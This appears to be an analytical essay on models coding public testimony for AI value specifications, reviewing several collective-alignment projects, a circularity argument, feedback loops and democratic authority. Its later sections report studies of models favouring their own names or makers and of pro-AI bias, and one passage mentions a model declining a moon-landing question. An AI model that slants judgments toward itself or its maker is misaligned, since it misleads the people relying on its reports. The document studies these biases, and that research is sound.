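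A better test would be to ask the speakers, or readers who had not seen any codes, whether two passages express the same concern. Researchers would then calculate the share of differing pairs to which a coder gave identical codes. The 100 nurses make 4,950 pairs, and in 3,575 of them the two nurses have different worries. The single heading merges all of these. A codebook that combined only the nurses afraid for their own skills with those worried about new colleagues would merge 600 of them, or 17%. The researchers would also have to count how often a coder separates people who share a concern, since giving every nurse her own code would otherwise get a perfect score.

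Several models and several human teams should take the test on the same interviews, under the same limit on the number of codes. If the models merged no more of the differing pairs than people did, homogenization would be a weak reason to prefer human coders. The researchers should also compare which pairs each coder merges. Five models might merge no more pairs than five human teams, but if the models all merged the same pairs, a second model would recover little of what the first had lost.

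## Where models stand between people and the values written for AI systems

Most studies of coding by models end in a research paper, but four projects collected people's views to shape how an AI system behaves. In the earliest, people did nearly all the work of turning what the public said into written principles. In the latest and by far the largest, a model conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and chose the quotations.

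### Principles edited by hand

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answers became training material. The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the organisers screened out anyone who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI.

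The participants used Polis to write statements and vote on one another's. Each had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, a rule that cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then turned the statements into principles by hand:

1. Moderators removed statements that were duplicated, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. They reworded statements where they could instead of deleting them.
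2. Researchers ranked the remaining statements by their support in both of the opinion groups that Polis found in the votes.
3. Two people independently split the statements into separate ideas, and three people independently merged those that overlapped. They settled their differences by discussion.
4. The team rewrote each result as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

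The ranking multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Huang and colleagues wanted to train two models on lists of similar length. Anthropic's own list of principles, or constitution, contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This put the cutoff at a score of about 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. In training, the highest-scoring statement counted no more than one that had barely qualified.

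The moderators' judgments could also become outdated. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. That was sensible in 2023, but many models can now send messages and operate other software, so a team repeating the exercise should keep the statement. Huang and colleagues published the participants' input and the code that produced the constitution, which makes such decisions easier to revisit.

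Huang and colleagues used a model only in training. In their method, Constitutional AI, a model compares possible responses against the written principles, and its choices are used to train the final system. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

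### An interview that participants could correct

Principles written this way can be too vague to guide a model. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example "The AI should always do the right thing", which participants in the Polis exercise submitted. The paper's method, moral graph elicitation, uses a model to draw out more detail.

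The participants were 500 Americans who, as a group, matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what the reply should take into account. GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone offered a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when the person had acted on it, or whom they admired for living by it.

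The interviewer was looking for criteria that people care about for their own sake. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open and wants it to allow an intimate conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues would call only the second criterion a value.

GPT-4 wrote the result on a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The paper's examples include three cards for honesty. One person attends to the strength of the evidence, another to how her words might be misunderstood, and a third to whether what she says feels true to herself. Cards like these would have distinguished between many of the survey respondents who asked for truthfulness but meant different things by it.

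Participants could edit a card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one. If GPT-4 had written *concerns about over-reliance* on the nurse's card, she could have changed it to say she wants to look at the patient first. None of the other three projects reports letting participants correct a model's account of their views.

Participants had less control over how the cards were linked. After deduplication, 85 values remained. GPT-4 grouped related values and wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most of those who judged a story said yes, the step from one value to the other became a link in the moral graph, which ended up with 100 links.

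Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value C wiser than A. The second vote counts for more because A was itself judged wiser than another value. An uncommon value can therefore rank highest if people recognise it as wise when they read about it.

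The votes are less independent of the model than they look, because GPT-4 also wrote the case for each change. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted it to write stories that made the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that this exposes the method to the model's biases. They report that the finished graph contained only one small cycle, where the judgments ran in a circle, but there would also be few cycles if GPT-4's stories always favored change in the same direction. A better test would be to write stories for the reverse change and show them to other participants. If most of those participants also saw a gain in wisdom, the votes would depend more on GPT-4's writing than on the values.

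In a survey afterwards, 89% of participants considered the graph fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. The project left out conflicts it could not resolve, which it reports happened about 4% of the time. Omitting them makes the graph easier to follow, but a developer would also need to know about them.

### Rankings that became proposals

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) later reported a fuller attempt to use public input. The later effort involved about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who had to be able to read English but could write in their native language.

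Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. To find out where they disagreed with it, OpenAI had a model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on principles of honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. But this figure compares people with GPT-5's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI says the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the text. If so, some of the agreement may come from that training, and the comparison could miss passages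 that participants would have rejected as written.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' input and drafted the changes, and a model then judged whether the written explanations supported each one. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the response to account for an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI says the researcher's approach will work less well with many more participants.

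Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Their job included considering risks that someone ranking a single response could not see, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI also says that changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec are less likely to pass. Public input therefore had the least influence over the rules that take priority when instructions conflict.

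Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations. Researchers could partly fix this by sending each draft and the reviewers' objections to the people whose rankings prompted the draft.

In a follow-up on its alignment blog, OpenAI examined a more direct form of input. After ranking the responses, participants had rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could also write and rate their own. A model doesn't have to infer the criteria people write themselves from their rankings. But participants did not see the criteria others added, so each person rated only their own additions, and the ratings don't measure how many others would agree with them.

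### Eighty thousand interviews with Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview about what they want from AI. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, says this is probably the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The largest earlier studies the company found, the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimony and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", each had about 60,000 participants.

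Anthropic's page about its interviewing tool describes how Claude and researchers divide the work. Researchers set the questions and goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers finalise it. Claude then interviews each person in their own language and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. In the analysis, Claude identifies themes and finds quotations, while researchers "validate and interpret the findings".

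For the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic built classifiers that run on Claude. They sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories. The largest was "professional excellence", at 18.8%. Concerns could receive several labels, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. Claude also chose representative quotations, which human reviewers checked before publication for details that might identify a speaker. The published description of this check is about privacy, so it does not show that anyone compared the quotations with those Claude had not chosen.

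Under these categories, the nurse's wish to be rid of charting would probably count as "professional excellence", which Anthropic defines as handing over routine tasks to concentrate on more valuable work. Her remark about the sepsis alarm fits "cognitive atrophy", and "my name on the chart" fits "governance", which includes unclear liability when AI causes harm. These labels are sensible, but they leave out her wish to look at the patient before the screen.

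Claude's questions also affected the answers to be classified. Many people began by talking about productivity, and Claude then asked what they hoped it would make possible. Someone who had asked for help with email might then say that she wanted more time with her family. Anthropic concludes that most of the hopes come down to living better, not simply working faster. That may be true, but people who are asked about a deeper hope will tend to name one. Anthropic could test this with its existing transcripts by classifying each person's hope twice, once from the first answer alone and once from the whole conversation. If many people's hopes changed category, the ranking of hopes would depend heavily on the follow-up question.

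A classifier's wording also affects how common a complaint appears. Claude sorted people's answers to the question about their concerns and found that 27% mentioned unreliability, while a different classifier that looked for this problem anywhere in the interview, in connection with decision-making, found 37%. Both figures may be accurate, since someone can complain about a false answer early on and name a different worry when asked. A developer who sees only one figure could still misjudge how common the complaint is.

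Anthropic also reports that hopes and fears often go together. People who valued emotional support from AI, for example, were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. The company acknowledges that its interview may have encouraged this by asking about hopes first and then about developments that would conflict with them. It argues that such an effect should be about equal for every topic, whereas the link ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the baseline. This is a fair answer about the interview, but it does not rule out an effect of the coding. A sentence such as "I tell Claude things I can't tell my partner" could receive both the support and dependence labels, and such overlap would be more common on some topics than on others. Human coders could check for this by reading a few hundred of the interviews that received both labels.

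Comparisons between groups need particular care, because errors that are more common in some languages can create false differences. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of people in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia. If the true rates were equal and Claude had found every case in Western Europe, it would have had to miss 59% of the cases in East Asia to produce this gap, which seems unlikely. The difference on governance, which worried 18% in North America and 15% worldwide, could come from much smaller errors. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews for further comparisons and reports that people in jobs more exposed to AI worry more about losing them. The reliability of that finding depends on whether Claude recognises the worry equally well across occupations.

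One participant wrote in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, that the results were "about what you'd expect" and that the mixture of hope and fear more or less matched the writer's own feelings. This slightly supports the summary, though a finding that people have mixed feelings about AI would fit almost anyone.

The signatories of the open letter against models in reflexive research could accept a model's count of how many people mentioned unreliability, but would object if it decided what people ultimately hope for. Anthropic can answer that its researchers wrote the report and drew that conclusion themselves, although they relied on categories and quotations that Claude supplied. In an account of an earlier test of the interviewer, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that different researchers might emphasise different parts of the interviews or reach other conclusions. It also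 notes that a text interview misses tone of voice and facial expression, so it would not have recorded the hesitation of the carer who paused for ten seconds.

### How closely Claude's labels match people's

The main report on the 81,000 interviews gives no figure for agreement between Claude and human coders, and refers readers to an appendix for details of the method. The appendix to Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) gives such figures for another study, of conversations in which people sought emotional support or personal advice.

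Three people labelled 11 conversations and discussed their disagreements. They then labelled 100 conversations independently, and Anthropic compared their labels with those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model.

| What the coder had to decide | Agreement between people and Claude |
|---|---|
| Whether the user mainly wanted Claude to produce content, such as a social media post | 93.9% |
| Whether Claude pushed back against the user | 89.8% |
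| Which types of emotional conversation it was, such as coaching or companionship | 84.3% |

All three figures passed Anthropic's threshold of 80%, but they measure simple percent agreement, which can be high just because a label such as pushback is rare. With so few conversations, the 84.3% figure also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The conversations came from users who had chosen to share them, for instance by reporting a bug, so they may not be typical.

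These results are encouraging for simple decisions about conversations of this kind. They provide much less evidence about the interviews, where Claude had to decide what a person wanted most. In the 2025 study, the human raters found it hard to agree on one topic per conversation because people combined several, so Anthropic allowed more than one label. The interviews presumably mixed hopes in the same way, but each person's hope received a single label. A newer version of Claude may have done better than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that needs to be tested separately.

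Anthropic also tested a sentiment classifier in the 2025 study. It correctly classified 92.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, and 67.6% of tweets when "neutral" was also an option. Most of the mismatches Anthropic reviewed arose because the classifier rated the tone of the language, while the test labels reflected the writer's opinion. For example, the warehouse worker's sarcastic "I'm sure it'll have our best interests at heart" sounds cheerful but is meant as hostile. For the 81,000 interviews, Claude rated attitudes to AI on a seven-point scale and counted 67% of people as positive, but tests of a tone classifier cannot show how accurate that figure is.

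*Clio*, a paper about Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, reports 94% accuracy at recovering the mix of topics in an artificial dataset. The tool's totals were nearly right on text whose topics the researchers already knew. This figure is easy to confuse with those above, but it does not measure how often Claude and a person would give the same interview the same label.

Participants' satisfaction with an interview also doesn't show whether a model classified it accurately. In the 2025 test of the interviewer with 1,250 professionals, 97% gave a score of at least 5 out of 7 when asked how well the conversation captured their thoughts, but they had not seen how Claude would classify it.

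Outsiders can check the coding in that test because Anthropic released all 1,250 transcripts with the participants' consent. An independent team could code a random sample by hand, have Claude apply the same codebook, and publish the recall for each code. Claude's coding of private conversations is much harder to check. In a pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers publish findings that were inconvenient for the company but gave them only aggregated results to protect users' privacy, so they could not tell whether Claude had misread a conversation.

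For the large study, Anthropic could have speakers of ten languages code 100 interviews in each language without seeing Claude's labels, which would show whether Claude's recall differs between languages. It could also show some participants the labels Claude gave their interviews and ask what was missing. They might point out hopes that no category covered.

### What reached a model

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral graph elicitation | OpenAI's collective alignment | Anthropic's 81,000 interviews |
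|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Researchers, through Polis | GPT-4 | Researchers, through ranking tasks | Claude, using a guide that researchers finalised |
| Who coded | Researchers, who split statements into ideas | GPT-4, with participants' corrections | A model, which compared people's rankings with the Model Spec | Claude |
| Who merged | Researchers | GPT-4 grouped related values, and participants voted on the links | A model or a researcher, depending on the method | Claude sorted hopes into nine categories, and researchers grouped these further |
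| Who drafted | Participants, with researchers' rewording | GPT-4, with participants' edits | A model or a researcher, then the research team | Researchers wrote a report, but no rules for Claude |
| Who checked | Several researchers, by consensus | Participants | Internal reviewers | Researchers |
| What reached a model | A constitution of 95 ideas, in training | Values cards, in a demonstration with GPT-4 | Changes to the Model Spec | A stated influence on how Anthropic builds Claude |

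Collective Constitutional AI has the best-documented path from participants' statements to training. A reader can trace a statement through moderation and rewording to a principle, and then to a model that Huang and colleagues trained on it. They trained that model for an experiment comparing it with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. In its 2025 post about the interviewer, Anthropic says more broadly that the project gathered public views "to shape Claude's behavior", but doesn't trace any particular principle to the Claude that customers use.

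For the moral graph, Klingefjord and colleagues document the steps from interviews to a specification but leave the training algorithm to future work, although they mention ranking the values to fine-tune a model. They illustrate a simpler use, in which they prompted GPT-4 to find and follow the cards that fitted each moment of a conversation about a child who refuses his medication. Anyone can see which card guided which reply, but a prompted demonstration does not show that a trained model would follow the cards across millions of conversations.

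OpenAI documents how participants' rankings led to changes in its Model Spec, which it said would appear in the next release. It is less specific about how those changes affect a model's behaviour. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so changing it should affect how models behave. To show that a particular change did, OpenAI would have to compare a model's responses before and after the change, ideally on the prompts where participants had disagreed with the old text.

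Anthropic describes the influence of the 81,000 interviews only in general terms. It says the results inform how it builds Claude, confirmed the importance of existing work, and raised new questions. The consequences it names are plans for research, including a further study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing over time and work on AI's economic effects. The report does not identify any principle or training method that Anthropic changed because of what people said.

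The lack of detail matters most where participants' concerns could conflict. In the interviews, 11.7% of people worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too agreeable or permissive. Anthropic might satisfy both groups with a model that refuses less often and disagrees more often. But it might also relax a restriction that some people in the second group wanted to keep. If Anthropic published the change with the interviews that prompted it, participants could see how it had weighed the two concerns and object if it had misunderstood them.

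## Whether circularity undermines the result

Part of the reason to ask people what they want from Claude is to learn where Claude's values are wrong. In the 81,000 interviews, Claude asked the questions and sorted the answers, so any correction had to pass through the model that might need it. This looks circular, and the worry would remain even if every label in the study were defensible. The argument has five steps:

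1. Developers gather testimony partly to correct a model's values.
2. A model interprets the testimony.
3. When a passage allows several readings, the model's choice depends partly on the values it acquired in training.
4. So where the model's values differ from people's, its report will lie closer to its own values than the testimony does.
5. So the correction will be weakest where the model most needs it.

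Step 3 is the doubtful part. A model may accurately report a view that its training discouraged, just as a vegetarian can accurately count steak orders. Misreading is more likely when a passage is ambiguous. For example, a model rewarded in training for prompt, complete answers might read the nurse's remark about the sepsis alarm as a request for a better screen, because it would seldom have produced a reply that held back an answer.

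The term "circularity" is used for several different worries. The model may have no category for what people say, or it may be biased towards interpretations that benefit it or its maker. Its errors may affect later models and people's opinions. Even an accurate summary may lack democratic authority if a model wrote it.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this toy model are invented and do not estimate how any real system behaves. Suppose 40% of people want an AI system to hold back its answer until they have made up their own minds. The model that codes the interviews starts with a prior (an expectation before reading) of 10%, and its report gives that prior a weight of 0.3:

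report = 0.7 × share of people who hold the value + 0.3 × prior

The first report is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10, or 31%. If the developer trains the next model on this report, 31% replaces 10% as the prior, and the second report is 37%. The table also shows what happens if people read each report and move a fifth of the way towards it.

| Round | Report, if people's values stay the same | Report, if people move towards it | People who hold the value after reading it |
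|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 31.0% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 37.3% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 37.2% | 37.7% |
| Long run | 40% | 37.6% | 37.6% |

If people's values stay the same, the model's bias disappears over time. If their values also change, the reported and actual figures both settle near 37.6%, and the original prior of 10% has a small but permanent effect. A researcher who then compared the report with a new survey would find perfect agreement and no sign that anything had shifted.

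The toy model also shows that step 5 is too strong. The first report moves 21 of the 30 points from the model's prior to the truth, or 70% of the way. With a prior of 38%, the report would be 39.4%, again 70% of the way. A model with a less accurate prior makes a larger error, but its report still closes the same share of the gap. Step 5 would follow if models gave their priors more weight when testimony was unfamiliar, which is plausible but needs evidence.

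However, step 5 is entirely right about a value for which the coder has no category. None of the testimony about that value reaches the report, so the reported figure is 0%. The next prior is then also 0%, and later rounds never raise it.

Repetition also removes a coder's lean only under favourable conditions. If the developer never updates the coder, every report will show 31%. If the coder always misses a quarter of the people who hold the value, whatever its prior, the reports will approach 30% and stay there. A developer can therefore expect repeated updates to correct a mistaken expectation, but not a constant tendency to overlook the same kind of remark.

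### Blind spots

One model's blind spot does less harm if another model or a person catches what it missed. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *When Models Disagree*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits.

On average, each model was 93% to 96% accurate in judging whether a comment supported or opposed the proposal. But when the models generated their own labels for the main argument, all four assigned the same theme to only 1.4% of comments, and 78% of comments received three or four different themes. Changing the model changed the wording of the labels more than rewording the prompt did. These results suggest that a second developer's model can produce a different reading, although the models Liu and colleagues tested shared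 many omissions.

Najera and colleagues then gave the models a list of 17 categories from an earlier expert study. The share of comments on which all four models agreed rose to 30%, and the share that received three or four different themes fell to 12%. Yet the models matched the human theme label only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues conclude that the list suppressed disagreement without resolving it. A fixed codebook can hide a blind spot in the same way, because each coder has to put an unusual passage in one of the available categories. A team that wants to learn from disagreement between models should compare the models' readings before settling on a codebook.

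A human annotator wrote labels for 40 of the comments without seeing the models' labels, then revised them after seeing what all the models had written. Of the 21 labels the annotator changed, 12 matched a theme that a model had already found, and 9 introduced a theme that neither the annotator nor any model had used at first. Seeing the models' labels therefore seems to have prompted some new thinking as well as some copying.

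Not every revision looks like an improvement. One comment supported the proposal because millions of families could not improve their health "due to financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". The annotator first labelled it *Proposal improves health of less-affluent people*. A quotation picked out by a model then made that label seem too narrow, so the annotator changed it to *Proposal improves population health outcomes*. The new label arguably leaves out the comment's focus on families short of money.

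None of the models' labels matched either of the annotator's two framings of that comment. This is weak evidence of a blind spot, because the models were prompted to give the main argument in one or two words, while the annotator wrote whole phrases. There was also only one annotator, and another might have chosen labels closer to the models'.

The comments were also about food policy. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for testimony about how AI should behave, where the model's own training is most likely to affect which values it identifies. People would need to read the interviews without the model's categories and list every value they found. Researchers could then ask the model for its own ranking of those values and check whether it had missed more of the ones it ranked low. If its misses were unrelated to its ranking, step 3 would be much weaker.

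### Readings that suit the model or its maker

Language models often favour themselves in other tasks. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments on eight models. In one, they asked a model to put either its own name or a competitor's beside words such as "wonderful" and "terrible". When tested on their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of the answers.

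GPT-4o's preference depended on the name it had been given. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the model through OpenAI's programming interface, where it wasn't given its name. It returned when they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was Gemini.

The effect was smaller in realistic decisions. Lehr and colleagues had models rate the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.8 and a Gemini-powered one 4.6. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.6 and 5.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not favour its own company's chatbot even when told its true name. Across all the decisions they tested, the models' answers favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. When they repeated half the tests with an instruction to be neutral, the figure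 was 64.9%.

A coding team should therefore leave the model's name out of the prompt instead of asking the model to be impartial. That may not be enough, because GPT-4o and Gemini also preferred words such as "me" and "myself" when the researchers assigned no identity, and because participants will often name the model in their answers.

Related studies test models as judges of model-written text, with widely varying results. *UDA* compares each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings and reports differences from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models underrate themselves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may score its own answers highly because they are better, and uses trusted "gold" judgments to separate quality from bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) finds that models which judge images and text can also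 favour related models. Among models built on Qwen, nine of twelve pairings showed this preference.

Circularity matters whenever one model writes a summary and another checks it. If the two models are related, the checker may approve wording because it is familiar. Circularity matters less when a model codes what people said, because the model did not write their words.

The evidence on whether models favor the companies that made them is mixed. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some companies' models play down controversies about their own company, in ways that only large statistical tests reveal. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports small effects in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate of the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035 was about 3.2% higher when the question mentioned Anthropic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the question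 mentioned Google.

A bias in favour of AI in general would be harder to remove by switching to another company's model, which could share it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus gave models job descriptions and asked them to estimate the salary. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%. If models also overrate AI when they code interviews, they might record the nurse's "I'd be glad" as enthusiasm and classify a refusal to use AI as a request for better safeguards.

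None of these experiments measured how a model codes people's values. Researchers could easily test this directly by taking 500 passages that criticise an AI company, making copies in which only the company's name differs, and having each company's model code both sets. If Claude labelled "I don't trust them with my notes" as *distrust of the company* when "them" meant OpenAI but as *general privacy concern* when it meant Anthropic, that would show a lean towards Anthropic. Researchers could also replace the AI system in the passages with another tool or a human assistant to look for a lean towards AI.

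### Feedback between models and people

In the toy model, people moved towards each report, but this caused only a small permanent shift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that can do more damage. A model produces several outputs, users choose the one they like best, and the developer trains the next model on their choices. Meanwhile, users' preferences drift towards the model's average output.

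If the developer trains only on these choices, an output with a large enough head start eventually displaces the rest, and users come to prefer it. Which output prevails depends on the starting point. But if each round also includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point. The bounds in the proof seem to guarantee this only when outside data makes up more than five sixths of the training mix, though less may be enough in practice.

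The original interviews could serve as such a fixed source. In the toy model, if half the testimony behind each report came from the first round of interviews, both people and reports would eventually return to 40%. That would be the wrong result if people had changed their minds for good reasons after using the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which an assistant's stored picture of its user's values shifts her values back towards her earlier ones. A team should therefore keep the old interviews for comparison, collect new ones, and ask people why their views changed.

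Feedback can also make people too confident. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a group in which a model learns from people's beliefs and reports them back. The people treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The group settles on a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of people plus one for the model, λ₁ is how much the model trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the model. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and one model, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each source less weight as the group grows, and that fact-checking has the opposite effect. Their proof also concerns an unknown quantity with a true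 value, so it can apply to how many nurses want to look at the patient first, but not directly to whether they should.

They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents' opinions on four controversial topics converged near one end of the scale. People would probably converge less, since the agents all share one model.

Results from real conversations are less clear. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of messages from users of a ChatGPT mirror site and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each of three model updates, the trend on the main measure turned downward. Among individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call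 the evidence early-stage, and other events at the time of the updates could explain some of it.

If double counting is the problem, recording where each statement came from helps. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to react less to repeated reports that derive from earlier AI output. In a simulated loop with simulated people, this training reduced drift and two related errors by 65% to 91% on average. A values project could apply the idea by asking participants whether they had read an earlier summary and separately analysing the responses of those who had.

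Nobody appears to have followed one group of people through several rounds of interviews, a published summary and a retrained model, so feedback in value coding remains a reasonable prediction without direct evidence.

### Whether the summary has democratic authority

Even if the coder had no blind spots, the result might lack democratic authority. Lazar and Manuali (2025) examine this question in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, which first appeared in 2024 as *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* They do not oppose, in principle, using models to summarize public input. A government that can process more comments can hear from more people, and citizens who see the other side's reasons may find it easier to accept a decision.

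These benefits depend on the summary not losing too much, favouring one side or inventing content. Lazar and Manuali doubt that models are reliable enough yet. They cite an attempt to use models on public comments about US AI policy, in which the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They also worry that models report common, uninformative points well but miss the few people who say a policy will seriously harm them.

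Their central concern is whether the losing side has reason to accept the result. Suppose the hospital uses the summary to justify showing alarm results immediately. The 25 nurses who want to examine the patient first might accept losing a vote, because they could check the count. But if they lose because of a summary whose accuracy they can easily challenge, they have a reason to reject the result.

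The problem is worse when a model combines opinions into a new statement. Anyone can reapply a voting rule, but it is hard to see how a model got from the opinions to the statement, and a second run may produce a different one. In high-stakes decisions, people would also have an incentive to manipulate the model.

Lazar and Manuali accept that civil servants who summarize consultations are biased too. They still hold models to a higher standard, because a person can answer for her errors, different people's biases tend to cancel out, and one model's bias can spread across many consultations. Developers can also adjust a model directly, so the public can reasonably expect more of it.

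A hospital that publishes a model's summary can take responsibility for it and name someone who must answer for mistakes, so the objection about accountability can be met. Human biases cancel out only if the readers differ, and ten analysts from the same company may lean the same way. The risk that one bias spreads widely is harder to dismiss, especially if many organisations use the same model.

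Enríquez and colleagues defend the use of models in deliberation more broadly. They agree with Lazar and Manuali that models should be kept away from formal decisions, and argue that a model which summarizes contributions helps people without drawing conclusions for them. But summarizing also requires drawing conclusions. To group the nurse's remark with complaints about over-reliance, a model has to conclude that they express the same concern. People may still make the final decision, but the model has affected which options they see.

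How much this matters depends on the stakes. Lazar and Manuali write that equality and authorisation matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for state power, and they see little harm in using models to help the public design chatbots. Rules for a system that affects hospital patients would need more authority. Anthropic avoids much of the objection by treating its interviews as information for its own decisions, but it could not then defend a controversial change by claiming that 81,000 people authorised it.

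### Testing the usual replies

Every reader has priors, as the most common reply to the circularity objection points out, so a model's lean toward its own values cannot alone justify excluding it. But the nurse's project is meant to correct the AI system, not the hospital's human coders, so an error that follows the model's own values works against that purpose. To test whether people lean as much as the model, a team could have several people from different backgrounds code the same interviews, then compare how far each coder's errors, including the model's, favor that coder's stated values. The team could identify errors by asking the speakers what they meant. If people leaned as much as the model, replacing it with one human coder would gain little.

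Another reply is that a company's staff aren't neutral either. This shows that in-house human coding has a similar problem, so it supports using outside coders more than using the company's own model. An employee who codes complaints about her employer has reasons to choose the milder label, and she may share the assumptions that shaped the model's training. The model is easier to test for bias, though, because researchers can rerun it on identical passages with the company's name changed, while an employee would notice the change.

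The most promising reply is that participants can approve the output. Klingefjord and colleagues let people edit their own values cards, which is strong protection against misreading one person. Approval of a finished summary is weaker protection. Lazar and Manuali suggest that people may approve a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, and that they might have preferred one they never saw. They add that participants would probably be more critical if more depended on the result. In one test of generative social choice, 84% said their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy very well, but 16% did not.

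A person also cannot easily notice a missing category. The nurse would notice that her own point about the patient was missing if she looked for it, but not that a colleague's worry was missing. A model's estimate of approval, like the scores in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, does not count as ratification, because nobody has agreed to anything.

Researchers could test whether participants' approval is good evidence that a summary is faithful by showing each participant three summaries in random order. One would come from the model, one from people who coded the interviews independently, and the third would be written to omit the participant's main point. If participants approved the faulty summary nearly as often as the others, high approval would be weak evidence of faithfulness.

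### Comparing safeguards

The safeguards below protect against different problems.

| Safeguard | A value with no category | A lean towards the model or its maker | Feedback over time | Lack of democratic authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People code a sample without seeing the model's work | Can find it, if the sample includes it | Can measure it, if the coders are independent | Gives a baseline for later rounds | Helps a little |
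| A coder from another developer | Finds it only if that model has no similar gap | Can reveal loyalty to a maker, but perhaps not a lean towards AI | Helps little | Helps little |
| Participants approve the result | Finds it if they can add missing points | May catch it in their own answers | Misses it if their views have already moved | Helps most, if they can also reject the result |
| The team publishes the transcripts | Lets outsiders find it | Lets outsiders measure it | Preserves a fixed record | Lets the losing side check |

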